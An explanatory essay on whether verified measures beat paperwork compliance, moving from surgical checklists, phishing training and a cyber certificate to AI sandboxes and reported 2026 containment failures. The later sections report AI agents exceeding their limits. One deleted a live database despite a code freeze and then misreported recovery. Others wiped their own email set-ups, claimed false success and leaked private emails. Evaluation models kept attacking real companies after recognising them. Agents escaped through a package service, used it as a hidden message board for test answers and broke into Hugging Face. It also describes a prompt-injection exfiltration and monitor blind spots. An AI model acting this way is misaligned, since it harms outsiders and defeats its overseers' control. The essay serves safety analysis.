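Unlike an outside inspection, a checklist depends on the people who use it. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud at three points: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, staff confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation, and check that any antibiotic needed to prevent infection was given within the past hour.

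Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a surgical checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries. They compared 3,733 patients from before the hospitals adopted the checklist with 3,955 from afterwards. The share of patients who died fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

Part of the improvement has a plausible physical cause. The share of patients who received antibiotics correctly rose from 56% to 83%, and three hospitals changed where they gave them, because patients often waited too long after a dose on the ward. Let *c* be the share of patients who get antibiotics on time and *e* the share of infections that timely antibiotics prevent. The infection rate is then proportional to

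$$1 - ec$$

Earlier research put *e* between 33% and 88%. Across that range, the better use of antibiotics would have cut surgical-site infections by about 11% to 46%. Infections fell by 45%, from 6.2% to 3.4%, so antibiotics could explain anything from a quarter of the fall to all of it. In one of the poorer hospitals, correct use rose from 30% to 96% of patients, and infections dropped from 20.5% to 3.6%.

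The study's main weakness is that it had no control group. Each hospital had a local project leader, a full-time data collector and management support, so staff may have taken more care because they knew they were being studied. Haynes and colleagues found that the presence of an observer in the operating room made no difference to the result, but that doesn't rule out a general effect of being studied.

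Hospitals around the world quickly adopted the surgical safety checklist. From July 2010, Ontario's government required hospitals to report publicly how often they used it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared outcomes in the three months before and after each hospital adopted the checklist, across 101 hospitals and more than 200,000 operations. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

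The checklist may still have had some effect. The odds of death were 9% lower afterwards, with a 95% confidence interval from 20% lower to 3% higher. If the checklist caused the whole difference in deaths, it saved about 64 lives in those three months. But the interval excludes anything close to the near-halving of deaths in the first study.

One explanation is that Ontario's staff filled in the checklist without doing the checks. Hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, and almost all the large community hospitals later claimed 99% or 100%. In an editorial on the study, Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted such figures (*The Hospitalist's Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*). A Dutch hospital that also made the checklist compulsory completed it fully in only 39% of operations.

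In that Dutch hospital, patients whose teams completed the checklist had 77% lower odds of death than patients before its introduction, while patients whose teams skipped it had 57% higher odds. Skipping the checklist should not have raised the odds above their earlier level, when nobody used one, so the checklist alone probably doesn't explain these differences. Presumably, teams were more likely to skip it for patients who were already in greater danger, and Urbach and colleagues also suspect a bias of this kind.

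A second explanation is that Ontario's hospitals had less to improve. Their death rate before the checklist was already lower than the eight hospitals' rate after it, partly because Ontario's figures included many minor operations. If most patients were already getting antibiotics on time, a team could go through every item honestly and change nothing. The first study may also have overestimated the benefit. Urbach and colleagues couldn't tell these explanations apart because they had records of deaths and reported checklist completion but hadn't watched what teams did.

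Other studies have had mixed results. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* reviews 25 of them, including one of an American programme that added team training, monitoring and coaching. Infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but overall deaths didn't fall, nor did infections after most other kinds of surgery. So better implementation may help without reproducing the first study's results.

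### Training against phishing

Phishing uses deceptive messages to get people to reveal passwords or open harmful links. Many organisations train staff to resist it, partly to satisfy regulators and insurers. Ho and colleagues tested this training on 19,789 employees of a large American healthcare provider over eight months in 2023. Staff received a fake phishing email about once a month. Those who clicked the link saw a training page, or an error message if they had been randomly assigned to the control group.

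On average, employees in the training groups had a click rate on the fake emails 1.7 percentage points lower, and their odds of clicking were 9.5% lower. The wording of the email mattered much more. Under 2% of recipients fell for a message about their Outlook password, but 31% fell for one about holiday policy. Over the eight months, 56% of all employees clicked at least once.

An attacker often needs only one person to click. Suppose 20 employees receive an email that fools 10% of untrained staff, and training lowers this to 8.3%. If the employees decide independently, the chance that at least one clicks falls from 88% to 82%.

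The training achieved so little partly because people hardly looked at it. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24%. Those who finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking in later tests than those who received one and didn't finish it, though people who finish such exercises may be more careful to begin with. But employees who completed several sessions with a static page of advice were more likely to fail later tests, perhaps because only those who kept clicking received several sessions.

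The provider also required everyone to take a security course once a year. Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between how recently employees had taken it and how often they clicked. This comparison wasn't randomised, and it couldn't detect a lasting benefit shared by the whole workforce. But it suggests that retaking the course each year did little to stop people clicking, even though an organisation could report that about 84% of its staff were up to date.

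The trial measured clicks in one organisation and did not count real break-ins. Training could have benefits that don't show up in click counts, such as making staff quicker to report a suspicious message.

### A certificate and its insurance claims

The British government's Cyber Essentials certificate covers basic technical protections, such as keeping software up to date and controlling access to accounts and data. According to the government, organisations with the certificate made 92% fewer insurance claims in a year, "proving it works". In its *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a minister instead said they were 92% less likely to make a claim.

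The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations, or about 0.6%, held a certificate in early 2024. Such a small group would make far fewer claims in total than organisations without a certificate, even if the certificate had no effect.

A lower rate of claims doesn't prove that the certificate works either, because organisations choose whether to get one. Let *s* be the claim rate that certified organisations would have had without the certificate, as a fraction of the rate among the others, and let *t* be the fraction of those claims that remain once they have it. The published figure gives only the product:

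$$s \times t = 0.08$$

If the organisations that sought certificates would have made 60% fewer claims than others anyway (*s* = 0.4), the certificate prevented 80% of the rest (*t* = 0.2). If they would have made 84% fewer, it prevented half of the rest. If the certificate had no effect, and the two groups had comparable insurance, these organisations would have made less than a twelfth as many claims as others even without it. Carefulness alone seems unlikely to explain so large a difference, so the certificate may well do some good, but 92% is a poor estimate of how much.

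The minister also said that organisations that require their suppliers to have the certificate have fewer incidents through those suppliers. Suppliers who certify because a customer insists are less self-selected than volunteers, but the customers who insist are probably also more careful in choosing suppliers. A large buyer could test this more fairly by introducing the requirement at different times for randomly chosen groups of suppliers, then comparing incidents between the groups already required to certify and those not yet required to.

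### Does verified change explain the results?

One explanation for these results is that a measure reduces harm when it forces a physical or technical change that someone verifies, and does little when people only record that they have completed the measure. The table shows how each case fits this explanation.

| Measure | What has to change | Who checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace inspection | Hazards at the site | A government inspector | 3% to 9.5% fewer injuries, depending on the study |
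| Checklist in eight hospitals | Antibiotics, identity checks, team briefings | Colleagues in the room and trained data collectors | 36% fewer complications, but no control group |
| Compulsory checklist in Ontario | The same, where staff carry it out | The hospital, which reports its own completion rate | 9% lower odds of death, possibly by chance |
| Phishing training | Nothing, unless the employee learns from it | Software that records completion | 9.5% lower odds of clicking |
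| Cyber Essentials | Software updates and access controls | Depends on the level of certificate | 92% fewer claims, with self-selection |

The effect sizes complicate this explanation. The California inspections, the Ontario checklist and the phishing training all have an estimated effect of about 9%, yet the inspections count as a success and the other two as disappointments. Ontario's result is uncertain, but a 9% fall in deaths from a cheap checklist would be excellent if it were real. The phishing effect is fairly certain but of little use, because attackers can send more emails. A small reduction is worth more when each patient or worker faces a limited number of dangers than when an attacker can keep trying.

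At one of the eight hospitals, complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0% after the checklist was introduced, even though staff carried out all six of the steps that researchers measured about as often as before (for 94.1% of patients before and 94.2% after). The team introductions and briefings, which nobody could measure, may have made the difference. Otherwise, something unrelated to the checklist reduced complications, and it may have done so at the other hospitals too.

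Cyber Essentials requires technical changes, but the basic certificate relies on a self-assessment questionnaire. Only the Plus version adds hands-on testing. If verification matters, Plus holders should do better than similar organisations with the basic certificate. Insurers could check this. The pollution audits in Gujarat best fit the explanation that verification matters, because independent engineers repeated the readings and factories then polluted less.

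Half a dozen cases can't establish a general law, particularly when the explanation was devised to fit them. But the explanation does describe the difference between two ways of using the same checklist. In one operating room, the nurse asks whether the patient has had the antibiotic, the anaesthetist says no, and the surgeon waits until the patient gets it. In another, the nurse ticks all 19 boxes after the operation, which is compliance theatre. Both hospitals report 100% compliance, but only the first team has reduced the patient's risk. To tell the two apart, someone would need to watch some operations or compare the ticks with the times patients received their drugs.

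### What carries over to AI

An AI developer could use a checklist in either way. Suppose one item requires the test environment to have no open internet connection. An engineer might tick it because the design document says there is none. Or the rule could require her to try to reach an outside address from inside the environment, and block the test until the attempt fails. Under the second version, someone has to close any open connection before the test can run, and another person can repeat the check. An essay in The Regulatory Review proposes a similar "proof drill", in which an organisation has to produce a record of a single outcome on demand.

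The phishing result also applies to AI, at least when people are trying to misuse a model. Someone who wants a chatbot to help with a crime can rephrase the request hundreds of times, so a safeguard that stops slightly more attempts may barely delay them.

Other parts of the evidence transfer less well to AI. A guard fitted to a machine after an inspection can protect workers for as long as the machine is in use, and the estimated benefits of OSHA's inspections built up over four or five years. An AI developer may replace its model within months, and the new one may fail in ways that the old safeguard doesn't cover. Slow studies would then describe systems that are no longer used. But useful studies can be quick. Haynes and colleagues collected all their data in under a year, and the phishing trial's tests took eight months.

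The causes of harm are also less well understood in AI than in surgery. The surgical checklist included steps that doctors already had good reason to believe in. For example, trials had shown that antibiotics prevent infections long before the checklist included them. Many of the steps in an AI risk assessment lack such evidence, so enforcing them strictly may not help.

Kroll and colleagues think that AI developers exaggerate how new their problems are. They see in information technology the same constant rush, weak internal controls and unwillingness to hear bad news that preceded disasters in other industries. They recommend giving safety staff senior roles, rewarding people who criticise plans and investigating near misses. These measures are sensible places to start, but much of the evidence for them comes from studies of disasters, which have the same weakness as the eleven cases above.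 AI companies that adopt these measures should therefore also measure whether they help.

Finally, all these studies relied on someone recording the harm. Injured workers file claims, and hospitals record deaths. But when a biased model passed over American patients for extra care, they had no accident to report because, as far as they could tell, nothing had happened. If a company introduced a safeguard that halved such harms, its incident records might not change.

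## What does a sandbox stop, and what does it let through?

Workplace inspections seem to prevent injuries because employers have to change something physical, such as fitting a guard to a machine. A sandbox is the nearest equivalent for an AI agent. The computer blocks any action outside set limits, whatever the agent is trying to do and whether or not the user is paying attention. This gives a sandbox an advantage over a warning or a policy, but only against harms that require the agent to cross those limits.

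### Telling an agent to stop, and stopping it

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was testing a programming agent made by Replit when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). The agent was under a "code and action freeze", a ban on changes to systems in use, and had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval.

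Most of this account comes from Lemkin's posts and from what the agent wrote when he questioned it. The agent's explanation that it had panicked is weak evidence of the cause, since it also wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data, which he recovered by hand. Whatever the cause, the freeze was an instruction and didn't remove the access the agent needed to delete the database.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered Lemkin a refund, according to SFist (2025). The company then began to separate development databases from live ones "to prevent this categorically", Masad said, according to The Stack. If an agent has access only to the development database, the live data will survive even if the agent misreads or ignores an instruction.

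An instruction makes an action less likely, while an enforced limit prevents it unless the limit fails. If an agent obeys a rule on 99.9% of the occasions when it could break it, the chance of at least one breach over 1,000 independent occasions is about 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Training has the same weakness. Anthropic reports that in one prompt injection test, attackers got past its Claude Opus 4.7 model on about 0.1% of single attempts, but on 5% to 6% when they had 100 attempts and could adapt.

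Alderson argues on his blog that AI developers have grown too comfortable with odds like these. He writes that nobody in conventional software security would consider a known flaw fixed if the fix worked 99.99% of the time. That standard is right for a single limit, such as a block on one database, but too strict for an agent's behaviour as a whole, because many rules can't be turned into limits. If an agent has permission to email its user's boss, an ordinary sandbox can't distinguish a tactful message from an insulting one.

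### The layers of a sandbox

A sandbox combines several limits. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends explicit limits for each component that can run code, including a restricted view of files, limited network access and no credentials unless someone has granted them.

A sandbox's file limits determine which folders the agent can see and which it can change. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) describes a sandbox that researchers built for their own programming agents. The agent could read the original code but not write to it, so it worked on a copy, and any damage it did there would not affect the original. At the end of the day, a person fetched the changes.

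Agents also start other programs, which need the same limits. Claude Code's sandbox applies its rules to every script or program the agent launches, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025). A sandbox can also hide the computer's other programs from the agent, so it can't interfere with them.

Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that prove to a service who is making a request. They are safest outside the sandbox. In the web version of Claude Code, the agent holds only a restricted credential, which it presents to a go-between program called a proxy. When the agent tries to save code to the hosting service GitHub, the proxy checks that the code is going to the agreed place, adds the real credential, which the agent has no access to, and forwards the request.

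Egress control limits the sandbox's network access, usually by blocking every address that isn't on an approved list. Anthropic says that file limits and network limits depend on each other. Without network limits, an agent under an attacker's control could send out any file it can read, and without file limits it could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

How hard a sandbox is to break out of depends largely on what it shares with the rest of the computer. The kernel, the core of an operating system, controls memory, files and devices for every program. A container gives the agent its own view of files and processes but uses the same kernel as everything else on the computer. *Tracekit Box* (2026) notes that a kernel bug in one container is a bug in all of them. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel. An agent that took over that kernel would still have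 to break the software that runs the virtual machine to reach the real computer.

Virtual machines are slower to start and harder to connect to the user's files and hardware. Stripped-down versions called microVMs can start in a few tenths of a second. Some sandboxes use neither containers nor virtual machines and rely on restrictions built into the operating system. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, considers containers weaker than microVMs but says the comparison with built-in restrictions is harder and depends on which attacks one expects.

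Anthropic uses a different barrier for each of three products.

| Product | Where the agent's code runs | Barrier | What a misbehaving agent can damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's chat website | Anthropic's servers | A container with an extra protective layer in front of the kernel | Temporary files, which disappear after the session |
| Claude Code | The user's computer | Restrictions built into the operating system | The project folder |
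| Cowork | The user's computer | A virtual machine | The folders that the user has shared |

The last column applies only if the barrier holds and the user has not connected the agent to anything else. If the user links Cowork to an email account, for instance, the agent can do damage there too.

### What a sandbox does well

An enforced limit works against an attacker, a careless user and a faulty model alike. For example, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into telling Claude Code to collect the employee's credentials and send them to an outside address. A sandbox that hid the credentials or blocked the address would have stopped the theft every time. It would not have needed to recognise bad intentions, which is a large advantage over any safeguard that does.

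Keeping credentials outside the sandbox has a similar benefit, because an agent can't leak a key it has never held. It can still misuse the key through the proxy, such as by saving bad code to the agreed place. But a stolen key is usually worse, since the thief can use it from anywhere until someone notices and cancels it. Cowork gives its virtual machine a temporary token for each session, which Anthropic can cancel without locking out the user.

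Sandboxes also benefit from decades of work on ordinary computer security. Anthropic says the standard components it used, which attackers had been testing for years, held up in every product, while the failures came from parts it had built itself. This is only one company's experience, but it is a reason to prefer an old barrier with a known record to a new one built specially for AI.

When Anthropic tried out Claude Code's sandbox internally, permission prompts fell by 84% because the agent could change files in the project folder freely and needed permission only for actions outside the sandbox's limits. People approve requests less carefully as the requests pile up, so they may also pay more attention to the prompts that remain.

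The 84% figure measures interruptions, so it doesn't show whether harm rose or fell. Users no longer review the actions that the sandbox permits, so an agent could delete a week's work inside the project folder without a prompt. They probably lose little protection, because testers rarely refused dangerous commands when Claude Code did ask. In exchange, they get a limit that doesn't depend on their staying alert. The trade looks favourable, but to confirm that, Anthropic would have to randomly assign users to work with or without the sandbox and compare the harmful actions in each group.

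The sandbox in Claude Code also lets the user approve requests to go beyond it. The original version of Cowork, the product for office workers, had no such exception. The whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no program outside was authorized to let it out.

### Thickness and coverage

People who compare sandboxes often ask how hard each one is to break out of. Which routes to harm it closes is a separate question. A virtual machine is harder to break out of than a container, but if both let the agent send email, neither stops it from doing harm by email.

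Suppose an agent's work has an expected loss of 100 units a year (the numbers in this example are invented). Of those 100 units, 10 come from the agent breaking out of the sandbox, 30 from network connections the sandbox leaves open, and 60 from services the agent has permission to use, such as email and a customer database. The table shows how much expected loss would remain after various improvements.

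| Improvement | Broken wall | Open network | Permitted services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 30 | 60 | 100 |
| A wall that nothing can break | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| No open network connections | 10 | 0 | 60 | 70 |
| Permissions narrow enough to halve the loss through services | 10 | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

More generally, let *w*, *n* and *s* be the expected losses through the wall, the open network and the permitted services, and let *t*, *c* and *a* be the fraction of each that an improvement removes. The remaining risk is

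$$R = w(1-t) + n(1-c) + s(1-a)$$

Even a perfect wall can't remove more than *w*, which is 10 in this example. A company that moved its agent from a container to a virtual machine would be wrong to conclude that it had dealt with most of the danger, because at least 90 units of risk would remain.

The formula overstates the improvements because it treats the three routes as independent. An attacker who finds the open network closed may try a permitted service instead. If half of the 30 units moved there, the total would fall only from 100 to 85. A failure on one route can also weaken the defences on another, because a limit on files or credentials does little once an agent has broken the barrier that enforces it. In Cowork's original design, Anthropic enforced two of the six main isolation mechanisms from outside the virtual machine's kernel, so that they would survive if the agent took full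 control inside.

The shares also vary with the job. An office assistant may have access to many services and no reason to attack its sandbox. A model being tested for hacking ability may have no permitted services, so nearly all the risk is that it breaks out. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) doubts that an ordinary virtual machine is enough to contain that kind of agent. He quotes a tester who found that a model specialised in cybersecurity could defeat one, and who blamed the number of features an attacker can probe. According to an extract from the same test that a reader posted below the article, the agent crashed a machine running Firecracker, a microVM with few features, but did not escape. It might have escaped with more time.

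### A leak through an approved service

Anthropic's Cowork had a strong sandbox with a gap in what it covered. Its list of approved addresses included Anthropic's own servers, which the product needs to contact to work. An outsider reported that hidden instructions in a malicious file in a user's shared folder could make Claude read other files there and upload them to Anthropic's servers, into the attacker's account. The egress control, which checks where data is going, allowed the upload because the address was approved.

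"The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," Anthropic wrote. Stronger isolation would have made no difference. Anthropic fixed the problem by adding a check inside the virtual machine that lets through only requests belonging to the user's own session. It also came to see that putting an address on the approved list allows everything anyone can do there, including things the approver never thought of.

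In October 2025 Anthropic had said of Claude Code's sandbox that even a successful prompt injection would be "fully isolated". The leak occurred in a different product, but the reasoning behind the claim fails for both, because a sandbox protects only against the routes it closes. By the test for theatre, the other product's sandbox gave no protection against a leak through Anthropic's own servers, although it gave real protection to every file the user had not shared. Whether a sandbox is theatre can therefore depend on the harm being considered.

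### Damage with permission

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of harm inside a sandbox. They set up six agents, each on its own virtual machine with email, a chat service and permanent storage. The agents could run any command on their machines, and some had administrator powers. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

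One researcher, who was not the agent's owner, asked the agent to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing it. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it suggested a drastic alternative and, with the researcher's approval, wiped its own email set-up, which the owner later had to reinstall. The agent reported success, but the secret was still in the mailbox on the email provider's server.

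The same agent gave a different outsider a list of 124 email records, with senders and subjects, and then the full text of nine emails unrelated to him. Other requests led agents to start background programs with no instruction to stop. No agent had to leave its virtual machine to do any of this, because the owners had granted all the access it needed.

Running the agents in virtual machines presumably still limited the damage to those machines and the agents' own accounts. On a personal computer, the same software would by default have had access to all of the owner's files and credentials. The agents also refused some requests. One refused to forge the sender of an email despite several attempts to persuade it. Another refused to alter stored emails, although it shared storage with the email server and the researcher argued that it had the technical means. Only the model's behaviour prevented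 that harm, which is a good reason to keep training and instructing agents even when they run in a sandbox.

Shapira and colleagues looked for failures, and a single example was enough to show that a failure was possible. They did not estimate how often agents fail, and they gave their agents very broad powers. The study therefore confirms that losses can come through permitted access, but it doesn't show whether closer to 60% or 6% of losses do.

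A case outside the laboratory had a similar cause. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026) describes an agent in Australia that cancelled a stranger's reservation while booking a gym class for its user. The agent had legitimate access to the booking service, which didn't check whose reservation was being cancelled. CoSAI concludes that no isolation would have prevented this. A sandbox controls whether an agent can reach a service, but something else has to control what the agent may do there, to whose property and up to what amount. In this case, the gym's software should have enforced those limits.

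### Narrower permissions

Security engineers call the remedy least privilege. *SkillScope* (2026) cites the definition used by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, under which users and programs get only the access they need for their assigned tasks. Applying it to an agent takes more than listing the services the agent may use. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes several levels of authorization. For an email agent, they would include whether it has a tool for sending messages, whether the current task requires sending one, who may receive it, how much of the mailbox the agent can read, and whether a second agent it calls on gets the same powers.

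Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, used 544 simulated tasks to test whether agents with more access than they need leave the excess unused. Each agent had three tools with modest powers and three with greater ones, and any of the six could do the job. To see how the agents reacted to setbacks, the researchers made the modest tools fail at first with temporary faults such as connection errors.

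Six of the eleven models used an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of the tasks. The best models did so in under 10%, but setbacks affected them too. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool straight away in only 5 tasks, but did so in another 13 after trying one modest tool and in 35 more after trying two. The results suggest that models will use a powerful tool granted as a spare, particularly when something has already gone wrong, though real setbacks may be rarer than in the experiment and newer models may do better.

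Instructions to prefer the less powerful tools helped, but less so after failures. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found that agents chose overly powerful tools less often when they could see how powerful each tool was, and that adding an instruction to this information worked better still. These improvements are easy to make when an agent needs both kinds of tool. When it doesn't, removing the powerful one is more reliable, for the same reason that separate databases are more reliable than a code freeze.

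### What isolation hides

A sandbox that contains an agent can also hide its activity from the people responsible for security. Many companies install monitoring software on employees' computers to detect attacks. When Anthropic offered Cowork to such companies, their security teams asked why this software couldn't monitor what Claude was doing. Claude ran inside a virtual machine, which the software could detect only as a single running program. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve records of events afterwards, but acknowledges that this doesn't replace live monitoring.

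If a sandbox makes incidents harder to notice, that could cancel the benefit of preventing some of them. Suppose a company has ten harmful incidents a year and staff stop each one after two hours, for a total of 20 hours of damage. If a sandbox prevents six incidents but hides the other four, so that each lasts six hours, the total rises to 24 hours. These numbers are invented, and a company without monitoring would have no visibility to lose, but the example shows why counting prevented incidents isn't enough to judge a sandbox.

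A sandbox can avoid much of this drawback by recording what happens at its own boundary. CoSAI recommends that it raise an alarm when it blocks something, since a silent block gives no warning that an agent keeps trying. The records should be kept where the agent can't alter them. In *Tracekit Box*, the sandbox also signs a record of each decision so that an outsider can verify it later. But an alarm for blocked requests would have missed the leak from Cowork, because the sandbox blocked nothing. Anthropic notes that the records of such a leak contain only a successful, authorised request.

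### Why permissions grow

A strict sandbox also makes the agent less useful, and people respond by loosening it. *Steerability via constraints* looked for the best sandbox that would run on an ordinary laptop and still let the agent use the internet and keep a shared memory. It used a virtual machine for full isolation but accepted a container when the researchers and the agent both needed the graphics processor, because a virtual machine would have been too cumbersome.

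Anthropic made a similar compromise with Cowork. The whole agent used to run inside the virtual machine, so the product was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. The company moved the agent's main program outside, so that only the code the agent executes runs in the virtual machine. This made the product more reliable, and Anthropic says the effect on security was minimal because the virtual machine still limits what that code can do. The company also moved some add-on tools outside, so the virtual machine no longer confines them.

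Agents also get more access as they become more capable. Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have rejected giving Claude enough access to bring down one of the company's internal services, and that such access is now routine. It believes that failures have become less likely but could now do more damage. If failures became five times rarer but each did ten times the damage, the expected loss would double. Anthropic argues that the agents' work is valuable enough to justify the risk, provided that the possible damage is limited. That may be so, but each new permission increases the damage an agent could do.

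Some users avoid the trade-off by not using a sandbox. In Prasakis's survey, fewer than 40% of the 68 people who used programming agents ran them in a sandbox. He recruited respondents largely through his own contacts and university, and treats the result as anecdotal. If it is roughly right, making sandboxes easier to use could prevent more harm than making them stronger.

Permissions also tend to grow because tasks change. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of an agent asked to summarise the open issues in a code repository. The agent only needs to read, and a read-only credential would have prevented an attack on it. But the user's next task is to repair some code, which requires write access, and the one after that may involve a different repository. A user who has to issue a new credential for every task will soon issue one that covers them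 all.

Several research systems try to solve this by granting permissions for one task at a time and withdrawing them afterwards. The hard part is estimating what a task needs. If the estimate is too narrow, the agent gets stuck, and if it is too broad, the protection is lost. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore recommends judging these systems by the legitimate actions they refuse and the trouble they cause users, as well as the attacks they prevent. When a system can't decide, it falls back on a permission prompt, ideally only a few times a day.

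## What did the containment failures of 2026 show?

In 2026 three organisations reported that AI agents in their tests had attacked or tried to deceive real companies and people. All the tests were cybersecurity evaluations, in which testers ask a model to break into a practice target to measure its hacking ability. Anthropic thought its models had no internet access, but they did. OpenAI's agents got through a working barrier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had connected its agents to the internet on purpose.

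| | Anthropic | OpenAI | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What staff believed | The models had no internet access | The models could reach the outside only through controlled services | The models had internet access |
| What was true | The connection was open | One of those services had unknown flaws that let agents out | The models had internet access |
| Did a barrier cover the route the agents used? | No | Yes, but it failed | There was no such barrier |
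| Known harm | Break-ins at several organisations | A break-in at Hugging Face and misuse of some other accounts | None |

### A connection that nobody tested

Irregular, an outside company, had built some of Anthropic's evaluations. In each one, Claude had to attack a fictional company and find a piece of secret information. Claude was told that the exercise was a simulation with no internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misunderstanding between the two firms had left the machines connected without either firm knowing. This is Anthropic's account, and Irregular was conducting its own investigation.

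Anthropic checked for containment failures only after OpenAI disclosed its own incident on 21 July. It searched 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and found six runs, across three incidents, in which a model had broken into an outside organisation's systems. The first two organisations Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed the break-ins.

The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 was the model in four of the six runs, all against a company that happened to share a name with the fictional target. In each run it eventually acknowledged in its written reasoning that the company was real, but continued the attack. It obtained passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

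Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 outside systems installed it. Early in the run, the model wrote in its reasoning that this would be a real attack if the internet was real, then concluded that the internet was simulated. An internal research model broke into one company's application but stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

Anthropic's test environment fits the definition of containment theatre better than OpenAI's or AISI's. It could not have stopped any agent that used the open connection, yet staff relied on it completely. They had switched off the misuse safeguards that come with released models, which Anthropic says is safe only if the evaluation is properly contained. Their false belief that the network was closed therefore probably made matters worse than if they had known it was open.

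Nobody staged this for show, but the barrier's effect is what counts. The verdict also applies only to the protection of outsiders, because the tests ran on machines with no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems or customer data, and that separation apparently held.

The first search, which used an AI agent to pick out the relevant transcripts, missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They included a fourth incident, in a single January run of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Misconfigured environments had therefore been in use, at least at times, for about six months before anyone noticed.

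Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but four known cases are a small test of a search this large. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which reads models' reasoning, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated. Claude could make the same kind of mistake when reviewing transcripts, although the search did catch this incident.

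The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, "do not establish an industry pattern". That is fair, but Anthropic would also have reported no incidents if it hadn't looked for them, so a developer's lack of reported incidents means little until the developer has searched its own transcripts.

### Was the false instruction to blame?

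In July Anthropic thought the incidents were mostly an operational failure. It had told the models they had no internet access, so they arguably had reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. It also thought Claude would probably have stayed off the internet, despite the missing barrier, if the instructions had stated which systems were in scope.

In September, Anthropic revised part of this account. Its researchers had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, and the copies classified 79% of it as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly stated this only about 1% of the time. Anthropic now describes the model's reasoning as biased towards whatever let it continue, and its behaviour as reckless.

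The researchers also restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and changed what it saw. When they added evidence that the internet was real, just before the model committed to publishing the package, the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it still acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of reruns, much as before. When told explicitly that it had reached the public internet, it did not upload the package by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

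Like the code freeze at Replit, the reminder of which systems were in scope was only an instruction. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since then.

Each rerun in these experiments began partway through an attack, so the model may have been continuing a pattern already in its transcript. A clear instruction at the start might have worked better. Other AI models graded most of the results, and Anthropic couldn't check all of them by hand. Even so, the results make it hard to believe that better wording would have been an adequate substitute for closing the connection.

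The most encouraging detail in the July account was Anthropic's statement that its newest model stopped by itself when it identified the target as real. When researchers reran that incident, the model kept attacking in most cases, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

### A real barrier and several warnings

OpenAI ran each agent in its own isolated environment and blocked direct access to the internet. Agents needed software packages, so OpenAI let them fetch these from Artifactory, an internal service that could reach the internet. This setup stopped some attempts to get out, but the agents that got out exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory.

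The agents were looking for answers to the test, an evaluation called ExploitGym. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August, those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed when they began using the package service as a message board. OpenAI had not intended agents on separate tasks to communicate.

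The break-in at Hugging Face followed two months of warning signs.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first message for other agents | |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package service | Around this time, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Scanned the internal network | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
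| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Found that agents had gained administrator access, then rebuilt the service and closed the known routes |
| 7 July | | Resumed cybersecurity evaluations |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | |
| 19 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | Received another alert and began to investigate |
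| 20 July | | Connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in and began to contain them |

During the break-in, agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

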